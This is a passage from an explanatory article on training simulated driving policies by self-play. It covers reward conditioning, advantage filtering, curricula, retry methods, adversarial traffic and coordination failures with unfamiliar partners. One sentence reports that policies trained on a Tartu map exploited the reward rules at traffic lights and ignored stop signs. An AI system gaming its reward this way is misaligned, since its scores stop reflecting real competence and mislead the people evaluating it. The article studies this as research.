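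Each road user optimizes its own reward. It earns reward for reaching its destination and any waypoints on the way, and loses reward for colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or accelerating harshly. Gigaflow draws the weights on most of these terms at random for each road user and gives them to the policy network as an input, a technique called *reward conditioning*. The same network therefore learns to act as many kinds of driver, from very cautious ones to a few that will drive against the traffic.

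No term in the reward depends directly on how another driver fares. Drivers share interests because a collision penalizes both, though not necessarily by the same amount. The weight on collisions ranges from 0 to 3, with a further penalty that grows with speed, so an aggressive driver may be penalized much less than the car it cuts in front of. This is a mixed-motive game, and how cooperative it is varies between pairs of drivers.

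The full run took just under ten days and produced a trillion state transitions, each a 0.3-second step by one road user. That amounts to about 9,500 years of driving.

### Learning to merge

To see how the policy developed, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested successive versions of it on a highway where an obstruction closed all but one lane, so several lanes of cars had to merge into one. They ran the scene 100 times for each version, with that version driving every car.

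| Transitions in training | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 10^8 | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 10^9 | Drove forward and avoided collisions, but could not merge across several lanes, so only cars on the right got through |
| 5 × 10^9 | Began to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10^10 | Sometimes merged from the left lane, but not reliably |
| 10^11 | All got through reliably, with no incidents |

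A harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, took ten times as much training. At first only the cars turning right got through. The policy later learned to make left turns and U-turns too, and after 10^12 transitions all the cars succeeded reliably.

A car in the leftmost lane has to cross the other queues, which is much easier if another car leaves a gap. The road and the obstruction stayed the same throughout training, but the car got better at finding gaps, and the cars around it presumably got better at leaving them, or at least at not hitting a car that took one.

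The distances in the report also suggest that traffic in the training worlds began to flow. Cars covered 3 million km in the first 10^10 transitions, or 0.3 metres per step, which is an average speed of 1 metre per second. Between 10^11 and 10^12 transitions, the average was about 5.6 metres per second, or 20 km/h. Some of this increase must come from cars learning to drive forward at all, but a car cannot keep up 20 km/h on a crowded map if the cars in front of it are stuck.

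### Running out of surprises

Success on this scale creates a problem for training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that as the policy improves, the data comes to be dominated by ordinary driving, such as cars following one another in a straight line between junctions. The value network can predict the outcome of these stretches, so their advantages are close to zero.

Their solution, *advantage filtering*, throws most of the data away. After each round of driving, the program estimates the advantage of every transition, ignoring its sign, and finds the largest. It keeps a moving average of these maximums and discards every transition whose advantage is below 1% of that average. If the average were 50, for example, it would discard transitions with advantages between −0.5 and 0.5.

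The filter discarded about 80% of the samples on average over the whole run and more than 90% early on, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the figure as "up to 80%". Training became 2.3 times faster because the program no longer spent time calculating updates that would barely change the network. In a shorter comparison, the filter also produced a better driver. Without it, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one driving benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

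The evidence that the learning signal fell is the researchers' account of what filled their data, and the fact that crashes became rare. The 80% can't measure the fall because the filter's cut-off is relative. If every advantage shrank to a tenth of its size, the filter would soon discard the same share as before. The share was also highest at the beginning, when the cars had the most to learn.

Near-zero advantages also occur in competitive games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many training samples from Generals.io, an online strategy game, came from positions where the outcome was already decided. After 24 hours of training, programs trained without these samples were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than programs trained with them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program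 that trains only on moves with large advantages, which made each round of its training about 2.5 times faster.

The difference between games and traffic shows up over a whole episode. Let V₀ be the chance of success at the start, V₁ the chance after one step, and so on until the final value, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The steps add up to the difference between the outcome and the initial expectation:

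outcome − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (outcome − V at the last step before the end).

Each bracket is a surprise, a change in the chance of success that the agent could not have predicted. If the estimates are accurate, the surprises are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), where p = V₀. The learnability of the task is therefore the total variance of the surprises in an episode.

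In a game between equal players that cannot end in a draw, the total is 0.25 every time. If nine moves in ten make no difference, the tenth has to account for all of it. For a car that arrives safely on 999 trips out of 1,000, the total for the trip is about 0.001. A filter can find the informative moments in either case, but it can't add to them. (As in the penalty kick, some of the surprise is only luck.)

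The calculation covers only success and failure. Gigaflow's drivers also lose reward for harsh acceleration or drifting out of lane, so they can still learn from trips that never came close to a crash.

### Three million kilometres without an incident

After training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured how far a car drove before it collided with something or left the road. The average was over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. At that rate, about one car in 920,000 has an incident during a ten-minute trip, the length of an episode in this test. The learnability of such a trip is about 0.000001.

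The test was much easier than training. Every car ran the same trained policy, set to prioritize safety, with a collision weight of 3, the highest value in training. Each world had 50 cars instead of up to 150. The researchers removed the random noise from the vehicles' movements, went back to a standard traffic-light system, and let the cars make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. They also made each car appear 10 cm larger on each side than it was, so that the others would keep a little further away.

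These choices are reasonable for building a reliable traffic simulator, which was part of the purpose, but they make the result hard to compare with human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and a rate as high as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures differ by a factor of more than 30 because the rate depends heavily on where people drive and what counts as a crash. Human drivers also never share the road only with copies of themselves, all set to drive as safely as possible.

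The figure of 3 million km therefore describes a population of drivers. It shows that the policy can create very safe traffic and take part in it, but not how safe one of these cars would be among worse drivers.

### Did the driver improve, or the traffic?

The merge test has the same limitation. Each new version of the policy drove the tested car and all the others, so they all improved together. This is built into self-play, as *TerraTransfer++* (2026) points out about its own simulated traffic. Some studies also score the cars as a group. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a traffic scenario counts as solved only if every controlled car reaches its goal.

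The crossing example, where a collision takes a mistake by both drivers, shows why it matters. Suppose that over the course of training, the chance of pulling out too early falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of failing to brake falls from 50% to 1%. These are the collision rates for each combination of driver and traffic:

| | Early traffic (fails to brake 50% of the time) | Late traffic (fails to brake 1% of the time) |
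|---|---|---|
| Early driver (errs 10% of the time) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Late driver (errs 1% of the time) | 0.5% | 0.01% |

A researcher who tests copies together sees only two of these numbers, the collision rates of 5% at the start and 0.01% at the end. The driver's improvement reduced the rate by a factor of 10 and the traffic's improvement by a factor of 50, for a total factor of 500. Another training run could also end at 0.01% if its drivers never learned to stop pulling out too early but became so good at braking that they failed only 0.1% of the time. Among early traffic, the trained driver from the first run would collide at 0.5% of crossings, and the one from the second at 5%.

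To separate the two effects, a researcher could freeze one version of the policy and have it drive a single car, while successive versions from the same training run drive the rest of the traffic. The maps, starting positions, destinations and reward weights would stay the same, and only the frozen driver's results would count. An intermediate version would be the best choice, since a beginner would crash whatever the other cars did and the final version might almost never fail. Repeating the test with a frozen driver from a separate training run would also be worthwhile, because a driver might do well in certain traffic only as a result of having trained with it.

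If better traffic makes driving easier, the frozen driver's success rate should rise as the traffic gains experience, but it could also fall. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play driving simulator, claims that more competent traffic generates "progressively harder interactions", as in Go and Dota. In those games, though, a better opponent is harder to beat by definition. Skilled drivers could still make driving harder for a less skilled one if they drove faster and left smaller gaps, or expected everyone else to react as quickly as they do.

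No published study appears to have run this test. The closest experiments vary something else:

- **The driver, in fixed traffic.** Gigaflow's scores on outside benchmarks, which supply their own traffic, rose during training before levelling off, so at least part of the improvement belonged to the driver. On the other hand, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found no steady improvement in the collision rate of their self-play drivers among cars that followed the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a hand-written car-following rule.
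- **The training run.** *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses *cross-play*, in which policies from separate training runs drive together. The policies come from the same stage of training, so this tests whether a driver depends on its own copies, but not whether it depends on its traffic being skilled.
- **The traffic during training.** *DriveZero* (2026) compares a driver that trained among recorded and IDM traffic with others that also trained among up to ten copies of themselves. Their average results were similar, even though the self-play drivers had twice as many training updates. A driver can evidently learn a lot from traffic that doesn't learn anything.
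- **The age of the traffic, also during training.** In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020), the second stage of training mixed 30% IDM cars, 30% cars with a policy from the first stage, and 40% with the current one. This was a way to train a better driver, and the driver kept changing.

The claim that better traffic makes driving easier therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how collisions happen. That reasoning is strong where a collision requires two mistakes, as in the crossing example, but weaker where drivers compete for space.

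### Learning to rely on other drivers

Easier traffic may also change what a driver learns. In the crossing example, the driver's own error rate stayed the same while the traffic improved, but a driver that is still learning can respond to safer traffic by taking less care.

Suppose, in a third constructed example, that two drivers meet and each is either attentive or inattentive. Paying attention costs 2 points. A collision happens only if both are inattentive, and it costs each of them 100. If a driver is inattentive with probability x and the other driver with probability y, the first driver's expected cost is

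2(1 − x) + 100xy.

Being inattentive saves a driver 2 points but adds an expected collision penalty of 100y, where y is the probability that the other driver is inattentive. It improves the driver's score only if the other driver is inattentive less than 2% of the time.

Suppose both drivers share one policy trained by self-play, and each minimizes its own cost. If they start out inattentive 10% of the time, attention is worth the effort, and training makes them more careful. If the rate falls below 2%, each can lower its cost slightly by being less attentive, so the rate rises again. It settles at 2%, where neither driver can gain by changing. They collide when both are inattentive, which happens in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of encounters.

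This is more dangerous than necessary. If both drivers relax at the same rate x, each has an expected loss of 2(1 − x) + 100x², which is lowest at x = 1%. The collision rate would then be 0.01%, a quarter as high. Self-play does not reach x = 1% because each driver's reward leaves out the possible loss of 100 that its relaxing imposes on the other driver. If each driver's reward counted both drivers' losses, a collision would reduce it by 200 and the shared policy would settle at 1%.

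| Driver's inattention | Other driver's inattention | Collisions per encounter | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 2.80 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.99 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 2.16 |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.00 |

In the fourth row, the driver leaves self-play and meets people who are inattentive 10% of the time. It is as careful as before, but it now collides in 0.2% of encounters, five times as often as in training. Among these people it should pay attention all the time, as in the last row. It learned to be inattentive 2% of the time because that was good enough among its own copies.

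Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that does not rely on other people's cooperation to stay safe, so they made some of the traffic worse. Up to 5% of the road users in training occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The others cannot tell in advance which ones will do this. The program leaves the faulty drivers' experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to deal with their mistakes without learning to make them.

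In the attention model, this can work very well. Suppose 5% of the drivers one meets are always inattentive, whatever the policy does. Then y can't fall below 5%, relaxing always loses at least 5 points to save 2, and the policy learns to stay attentive all the time. Any share above 2% would have the same effect. Gigaflow's faulty drivers are inattentive only some of the time, so the real share is lower. It is also unclear how much they contributed, because the researchers' comparisons remove other features, such as noise and reward conditioning, but not this one.

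*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies that researchers trained with ideas from Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. The policies did worse than Gigaflow's on outside benchmarks, probably in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs and exploited the reward rules at traffic lights, which probably lowered their scores too, so the scores do not measure the effect of that reliance alone.

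The attention model leaves out a lot. A neural network does not get tired or lose anything by looking at the road, so the 2 points are better understood as the penalty for caution, such as slowing down at a junction in case someone pulls out. Caution also comes in degrees, and one careful driver can't always prevent a crash. People can notice that another driver is looking at a phone and keep their distance, whereas the drivers in the model know only how attentive other drivers are on average.

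The model also assumes that the two drivers' lapses are independent. But heavy rain affects both drivers at once, and copies of one network may misjudge the same situation in the same way. If the copies always lapsed together, a 2% rate of inattention would cause collisions in 2% of encounters instead of 0.04%. Training would then reduce inattention, since a driver could no longer rely on a careful partner.

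The model also doesn't include a penalty for when two overly careful drivers wait for each other. After 100 billion transitions, a self-play driver in *CounterPlay* (2026) still had problems with yielding and running out of time, and in one case it nearly stopped among other self-play cars.

Finally, both drivers have to use the same rate. If one always paid attention and the other never did, they would never collide, and their combined cost would be 2 instead of 4. Neither would gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. But the drivers need some way to tell who should be careful, such as a give-way sign. If each assumes the other is paying attention, they will crash every time they meet.

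## Do hard situations run out in self-play traffic?

A trip can fail without a crash, as when a driver waits for a gap that never comes or two drivers each wait for the other. Three studies published between July and September 2026 differ on whether self-play traffic stops producing such difficulties as it improves or keeps producing new ones.

*TerraZero* claims that better traffic makes interactions progressively harder, as in Go. Koprulu and colleagues make a narrower claim, that self-play keeps supplying scenes at the edge of what the policy can do. According to *CounterPlay*, a policy masters common situations early, and further training mostly repeats the failures that remain. An older paper, *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), is more pessimistic, arguing that drivers with a shared objective learn to cooperate, which makes their traffic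 "increasingly uneventful and repetitive".

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) is a precedent for the optimistic view. Its setting was a short stretch of road where many cars in the left lane had to move right while most cars in the right lane had to move left. A car earned 100 points for reaching its exit and lost 500 for a collision. A driver trained only among rule-based cars adapted too closely to their habits, so the author kept adding trained drivers to the pool that supplied the traffic. The rate of successful merges rose from 63% to over 98%. The paper describes the growing pool as a more diverse and complex environment, and it may well have been. But learnability, p(1 − p), is 0.23 at a success rate of 63% and only 0.02 at 98%, so a driver can have less to learn even as the traffic becomes more complex.

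### What each study measured

*TerraZero* makes its claim about harder interactions in a review of earlier work. Its benchmarks score finished drivers, so they can't show whether the traffic became harder to drive in during training. The simulator's designers also built in a good deal of difficulty, including scripted roadworks, crashed vehicles, pedestrians who cross in the middle of the block, and rule-based cars that can switch between cautious and assertive driving partway through an episode. On InterPlan, a test built from such rare situations, the driver scored 70.87 out of 100, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. *TerraZero* attributes this result to the scripted scenes, which resemble those in the test. If that is right, much of the useful difficulty came from the designers rather than from the cars' learning.

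Koprulu and colleagues do offer a mechanism. An update that improves some of the cars in a scene also changes their paths, and the new paths create conflicts for other cars. If one car learns to reach a junction two seconds sooner, it may meet a second car that used to clear the junction before it arrived. The second car's task is then harder, even though its own driving hasn't changed. This should happen more often in scenes with more cars.

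No experiment in the paper isolated this effect, but some of its other measurements bear on it. The training methods that learned fastest also ended with the lowest learnability, so the supply of half-solved scenes shrank, even if it never ran out. The ranking of scenes also kept changing. With success-based scores, the correlation between one ranking of the top 100 and the ranking five rounds later was only 0.1 to 0.25. New conflicts would cause this turnover, but so would chance. In a scene with two cars, the score for one run is 0.25 if exactly one of them arrives and zero otherwise. If each car fails 2% of the time, about one run in 25 gets the maximum score by chance alone.

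The evidence on crowded scenes is mixed. Scores based on estimated regret increasingly favoured scenes with more cars than average, as the argument predicts. Scores based on success shifted towards scenes with few cars. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to how the score pools the cars. One failure among two cars gives a success rate of p = 0.5 and a score of 0.25, while one failure among 20 gives p = 0.95 and a score of 0.0475.

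*CounterPlay* has the most direct evidence. It took a policy trained by self-play for 100 billion transitions and tested it on 1,000 highly interactive scenes from BehaviorBench, a benchmark that repeats each scene with eight kinds of traffic. The policy completed 68.4% of the trips, timed out on 23.1%, had a collision on 8.3% and left the road on 0.2%. After another billion transitions of ordinary self-play, the policy completed only 4.9% of the trips on which it had timed out.

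After 100 billion transitions, another billion of ordinary self-play still reduced crashes. It fixed 30% of the trips that had ended in a collision for which the car was at fault, and the overall rate of such collisions fell from 3.75% to 2.17%. It had almost no effect on timeouts, but a billion transitions is only 1% more training, which is too little to show that the timeouts would never go away. Some timeouts may also be a few seconds' hesitation rather than real deadlocks, since training episodes last about nine seconds.

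The starting policy scored about the same in familiar and unfamiliar traffic, so unfamiliarity does not explain the failures. In four of the eight kinds of traffic, the policy's own network drove the other cars. Its published scores average 59.5 in those four and 57.6 in the rest. (A trip scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping.) The copies' driving style mattered more. Set to its normal style, the policy scored 68.5 among aggressive copies, 60.6 among normal ones and 49.4 among cautious ones. Cautious drivers are unlikely to hit anyone, but presumably they hold up a car that is also inclined to wait.

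*TerraZero*'s driver has a similar remaining weakness. On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, it scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along its route.

### An easier average with a hard remainder

Most of these claims can be true at once because they describe different scenes. The constructed example below has a training set of routine scenes, crowded scenes and a few scenes in which the cars always end up waiting for each other.

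| Scenes | Share of the set | Success early in training | Success late in training | p(1 − p) early | p(1 − p) late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Crowded | 8% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Deadlocked | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole set | 100% | 46% | 94% | 0.232 | 0.021 |

On average, the task has become much easier, and average learnability has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. That fits the "uneventful" traffic Zhang and colleagues describe. But learnability in the crowded scenes has risen, and they now account for about 96% of the total in the set. These scenes are the persistent supply of hard situations that Koprulu and colleagues have in mind, though a program that chooses scenes at random picks one only 8% of the time.

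The deadlocked scenes are consistent with *CounterPlay*. They now account for a third of all failures, but the cars learn nothing from them because every attempt fails, so more practice of the same kind doesn't help. Self-play may also create deadlocks. If training has made every car more willing to give way, two cars may both wait where one would once have pushed through, perhaps causing a crash. This is a guess, because none of the studies tracked how the number of timeouts changed over training.

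*TerraZero* makes a different kind of claim, that interactions become progressively harder. For this to be true, there would have to be scenes in which the same driver does worse as the traffic gains experience, and no row of the table describes one. The mechanism that Koprulu and colleagues propose could produce them, at least for some cars for a time. The frozen-driver test proposed earlier would show how common such scenes are.

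### Self-play against training alone

*DriveZero* found no consistent advantage for drivers trained in self-play traffic over a driver trained alone among recorded and rule-based cars. The self-play drivers should have been better if self-play traffic taught skills that scripted traffic can't. Over six tests on nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark, the best self-play driver averaged 93.11 and the driver trained alone averaged 93.01. The self-play driver scored higher on three tests and lower on the other three. Three other self-play runs, with added disturbances such as sudden braking by the car in front, or with data augmentation, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4.

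Whether the self-play drivers had more experience than the driver trained alone depends on whether one counts worlds or cars. The self-play drivers had 4,800 updates and the other driver 2,400, but the self-play runs simulated only a quarter as many worlds at a time. This comes to about 26 billion world-steps for self-play and 52 billion for the driver trained alone. However, each self-play world could contain up to 11 cars driven by the policy instead of one.

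The researchers suspect that the benchmark hides the benefit of self-play. Other cars react in only half of the tests, and there they follow IDM, the same rule that controlled traffic when the driver without self-play was trained. A driver gains nothing in these tests from having learned to negotiate. The researchers chose self-play for the small fleet of real cars on which they have tried the system, arguing that cars driven by a policy respond more naturally. They report no comparison on the road, so their choice is not evidence that self-play improved the driving.

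### Choosing scenes by what is left to learn

If most scenes are easy and a few are not, the cheapest remedy is to practise the few. Koprulu and colleagues built a system called CL4AD to do this in a simulator that runs 800 recorded traffic scenes at once. Every two million interactions, the program chooses a new batch. Half the time, as long as any are left, it draws scenes that it has not yet tried. Otherwise it returns to scenes that it has already scored, and picks the scene with rank r with a probability proportional to

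r^(−1/β),

where the scene with the highest score has rank 1. The program mixes in a second rule, with a weight of 10–30%, that favours scenes it has not visited for a long time.

The number β controls how strongly the program concentrates on the top of the list. At β = 1, the first scene is 100 times as likely to be chosen as the hundredth, and at β = 4 only about three times as likely. Earlier work on curricula mostly used values between 0.1 and 1, while Koprulu and colleagues did best with 2 or 4. They argue that each update changes the policy so much that old scores soon become misleading, so it is safer to spread the practice over more scenes.

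They tried several scores, including learnability and one estimate of regret that takes the highest return a car has ever obtained in the scene and subtracts the return that the value network currently expects. The highest past return stands in for the best attainable return, which is unknown. In self-play, the car may have obtained that return alongside earlier versions of the other cars. If another car gave way then but its current version never does, the estimate will include a gap that no policy could close. Even so, this was the most reliable of the regret scores they tested.

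A score that averages the size of the advantages did less well with 1,000 scenes and barely beat random choice. Cars in this simulator keep driving after a collision, so crashes produced large surprises and raised the scores of their scenes, whether or not the policy was close to solving them. Advantage filtering solves a simpler problem because it discards uninformative steps after the driving is done and doesn't have to predict which scene will be worth driving next.

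With 1,000 training scenes, the curriculum reached 99% success on new scenes a billion interactions sooner than random choice, which saved 77% of the training time. The best scores cut the number of interactions needed by over 55% with 10,000 scenes, and learnability cut it by 72% with 80,000. Scoring the scenes took about 1% of the running time. At the largest scale, favouring scenes with many cars worked as well as the curriculum, which gives some support to the idea that agents still have more to learn from crowded scenes. With 1,000 scenes, this method was much slower than the curriculum.

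The savings are large, but the 99% success rate comes from a lenient test. The goals in the test scenes were only about one second of driving ahead, and a car that reached its goal counted as a success even if it had collided. The result shows that choosing scenes speeds up the early and middle parts of training, but it provides little evidence about the failures that remain at the end.

*CounterPlay* also tested this by training its already well-trained policy for another billion transitions with an adapted version of the CL4AD curriculum. The score rose from 58.53 to 58.79, hardly more than the 58.69 that ordinary self-play achieved. We would expect this if the remaining failures resemble the deadlocked scenes in the table, because the curriculum passes over scenes that always fail, just as it passes over easy ones.

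### Going back and driving differently

*CounterPlay*'s own method works on the failures directly. It relies on reward conditioning, which lets one network drive in many styles, and on the fact that a simulator can return to any moment it has saved. When a car fails its task, the program does the following:

1. **Find the moment to go back to.** The program looks at states saved between half a second and six seconds before the failure. It takes the highest value estimate in that window and the estimate at the failure, and finds the midpoint. It then picks the latest saved state whose estimate was still at or above the midpoint. If the estimates were 0.8 at best and 0.2 at the end, it would go back to the last state with an estimate of at least 0.5.
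2. **Drive on in other styles.** From that state, the program runs the scene once in the car's original style and once in each of five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and react. All the runs share the same random numbers, which makes it less likely that a retry succeeds by luck.
3. **Reject harmful successes.** A retry counts only if the car completes its task safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that did not do so before, or does so any earlier. If several retries qualify, the program prefers those in which fewer other vehicles come to harm, then the one that arrives soonest.
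4. **Repeat the winner.** The program runs the best retry again with new random numbers and discards it if it fails.
5. **Teach the normal style.** The network learns to reproduce the successful driving when its style input is set to normal, so nobody has to tell it in advance which scenes call for boldness.

The search found an acceptable retry for 41% of the failures it examined, and 88% of those passed the repeat, so it produced a usable lesson about 36% of the time. The retries took up 27% of the billion transitions, and ordinary self-play used the rest. These are the scores on the interactive scenes, together with some of the comparisons:

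| Use of the extra billion transitions | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 58.5 |
| Ordinary self-play | 58.7 |
| Choosing scenes by learnability | 58.8 |
| Going back, then retrying in the same style | 59.8 |
| Going back, then retrying only in the aggressive style | 65.8 |
| Full method with five styles | 66.6 |

The change of style accounts for most of the gain. Choosing the right moment to go back to matters less, since always going back three seconds still gave 65.2. The full method repaired 45.9% of the timeouts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary self-play. Based on the published repair rates, completed trips rose from 68% to about 79%. However, the new policy failed on 4.9% of the trips that the old one had completed, slightly more than the 3.7% for ordinary self-play.

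The method taught the car something about when to drive aggressively, rather than just making it more aggressive. When the researchers set the starting policy's style input to aggressive, without any further training, it scored 69.9, which is better than the improved policy scored in its normal style. But it collided on 4.4% of trips, against 2.6% for the improved policy. When the improved policy also drove aggressively, it scored 73.6 and collided on only 1.9% of trips. The comparison also shows that the starting network could already get through many of the situations where it kept failing, but ordinary self-play gave it little reason to drive that way in its normal style.

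The filter in step 3 rejects a retry that causes a crash, but not one that forces another car to brake hard or wait longer. A car could therefore learn to resolve a standoff by taking the gap and making its neighbour wait. The researchers did not measure how the improved policy affected other vehicles, and they name this as a limitation, along with having tested only one starting policy.

### Traffic that causes trouble on purpose

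Researchers can train some of the traffic to create difficult scenes instead of searching for them. According to *CounterPlay*, *ADV-0* and *World models as adversaries*, both from 2026, adapt a driver to traffic trained to expose the driver's failures. In effect, they turn part of the traffic back into a competitive game, in which the co-players improve by making the driver's task harder.

An adversary whose only aim is a collision can easily cause one. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If another car pulls out ten metres ahead and stops across the lane, braking can't prevent the crash. If there is also no room to swerve, the best attainable success rate is zero, and the driver has nothing to learn except perhaps to keep away from everyone, which would lead to more timeouts. Such scenes are also unrealistic,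 because hardly any real drivers would crash on purpose to stop someone else from reaching their destination.

In a symmetric board game, the loser can always copy the winner's policy. A driver that another car is trying to hit gains nothing by copying the attacker, because avoiding a collision is a different task from causing one and is usually harder.

Researchers have therefore limited what their adversaries can do. Some require that the adversary would not have hit the car on its original recorded path, or that some physically possible path avoids the crash. Zhang and colleagues object that scenes built this way can still be much too easy or too hard for the driver in training, because the checks don't depend on that driver's current ability.

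Their alternative is a teacher that has to solve its own problems. The teacher, which is a second policy, controls a few of the cars in a scene, and the student controls the rest. The program then runs the scene again from the same start with the teacher driving every car. The teacher's reward is

student's collisions − teacher's collisions + β · realism,

where the realism term is higher when the driving stays close to recorded human driving, and β sets its weight. Leaving realism aside, an easy scene earns the teacher 0 − 0 = 0. A scene in which one collision is unavoidable earns 1 − 1 = 0. Only a scene in which the student crashes and the teacher does not earns 1. A plain adversary would get 1 for the unavoidable collision as well. The difference between the two collision counts is an estimate of the student's regret, with the teacher's performance in place of the best attainable one.

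The teacher could still make an impossible scene look solvable if its aggressive cars can tell who is driving the others, because they can attack the student and go easy on the teacher. To prevent this, the program records the aggressive cars' actions in one of the two runs and replays them exactly in the other, so the student and the teacher face the same behaviour. This makes the scene somewhat less realistic, since a replayed car can't react to a driver who does something new. Zhang and colleagues also divide the teacher into two parts, one that creates the problem and one that demonstrates a solution, so that the demonstrator can't coordinate in any way that the student couldn't also learn.

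They report significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and rare scenes, and better results than adversarial methods when they used the resulting traffic to train a complete driving system. They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium and the policies can represent any behaviour, the student will fail a reasonably realistic scene only if every solution to it is much less realistic than the failure. The proof relies on the fact that if the teacher could do better in the student's place, the student could improve by imitating it. At equilibrium, the teacher can gain nothing by looking for harder scenes, so this curriculum also ends.

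## Why can an unfamiliar partner do more harm than an unfamiliar opponent?

After training, an agent meets others it did not train with, such as people, programs from other developers, or agents from another run of its own training method. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any of them. But in a cooperative game, two policies that each work perfectly with copies of themselves can fail completely when paired with each other.

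### The minimax guarantee

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It applies to zero-sum games with two players and a finite number of choices, provided the players may randomise. J(π, σ) is again the agent's expected return when it follows π and its opponent follows σ. The theorem is

max over π of [ min over σ of J(π, σ) ] = min over σ of [ max over π of J(π, σ) ] = v.

On the left, the agent commits to a policy first and the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the agent. On the right, the opponent commits first and the agent picks its best reply. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the left side can't be larger than the right. The two sides are equal by the theorem, and v is the *value of the game*. In the penalty kick example, v is a scoring rate of 0.5 for the kicker. A keeper who dives each way half the time holds every kicker to that rate, and a kicker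 who shoots each way half the time scores at that rate against every keeper.

Let π* be the agent's policy in an equilibrium. It reaches the maximum on the left, so its worst result against any opponent is v, and J(π*, σ) ≥ v for every σ. An opponent who plays badly can't lower the agent's result below v and may raise it, though perhaps not by much. Against the example kicker, who favours the left, the equilibrium keeper saves only half the shots, while a keeper who always dived left would save 70%.

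Equilibrium policies from separate training runs are also interchangeable. Suppose two runs each find an equilibrium, and the first player's policy from one run plays against the second player's policy from the other. The first policy secures at least v, and the second holds any opponent to at most v, so the result is exactly v, even if the runs found different equilibria.

The guarantee holds for an equilibrium strategy but not for every network trained by self-play, and KataGo lost to a program trained specifically to beat it. Most opponents, however, have not trained solely to beat one program. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ask why programs for Go, Dota and StarCraft did so well against human experts when they had never met a human in training. They answer that these games are competitive, and they illustrate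 this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program picks a branch where it expects 3 points, the score it would get if the human made the best reply. The human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the human makes the right choice. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest score in the tree.

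### Two cars in a narrow passage

Mistakes are not even necessary. In another constructed example, two cars meet in a narrow passage and have to pick a side at the same moment. If both keep right, or both keep left, they pass. If one driver keeps right and the other keeps left, they block each other. These are the rates at which they pass:

| Policy | With its own copy | With a driver who keeps right | With a driver who keeps left |
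|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps right | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always keeps left | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks a side at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Self-play leads to one of the first two policies. A driver that keeps right slightly more than half the time does best among its copies by always keeping right, so training amplifies whatever small bias the network started with. Drivers from the same run then always succeed when tested together. But if a share r of the runs keeps right, pairings across runs fail at a rate of 2r(1 − r), which is 50% when the runs split evenly and 18% when nine in ten settle on the same side.

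Keeping right is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others follow it. A task may need many conventions. If five independent two-way choices all have to match, agents from two separate training runs succeed together only 1 time in 32.

In the passage, a driver who picks a side at random passes half the time whatever the other driver does, and no policy has a better worst case. But this policy does badly when paired with a copy of itself, so self-play moves away from it and settles on one that never passes in the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the equilibrium policy is also the safest.

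An unfamiliar partner can do more harm as it becomes more skilled. A driver early in training might keep left 60% of the time. It then passes a copy of itself 52% of the time and a stranger who always keeps right 40% of the time. By the end of training it always keeps left, so it always passes its copies but never the stranger.

The driver gets no warning of this in training. It succeeds 100% of the time, so the task's learnability is zero, and it never meets a car on the other side. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) describe the same difference between cooperative and competitive games in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. An opponent that is learning keeps giving a player new experience, but in a cooperative game with several equilibria, neither player has any reason to leave the first one they find.

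### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a dish and deliver it. Both get 20 points for each soup. In some of the five kitchens tested, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In others, they have to divide the work, for example by passing onions over a counter.

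The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the data in two. A network that imitated the first half served as a training partner, and a network that imitated the second half stood in for a human in the tests. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of learning agents, and agents trained with the first network.

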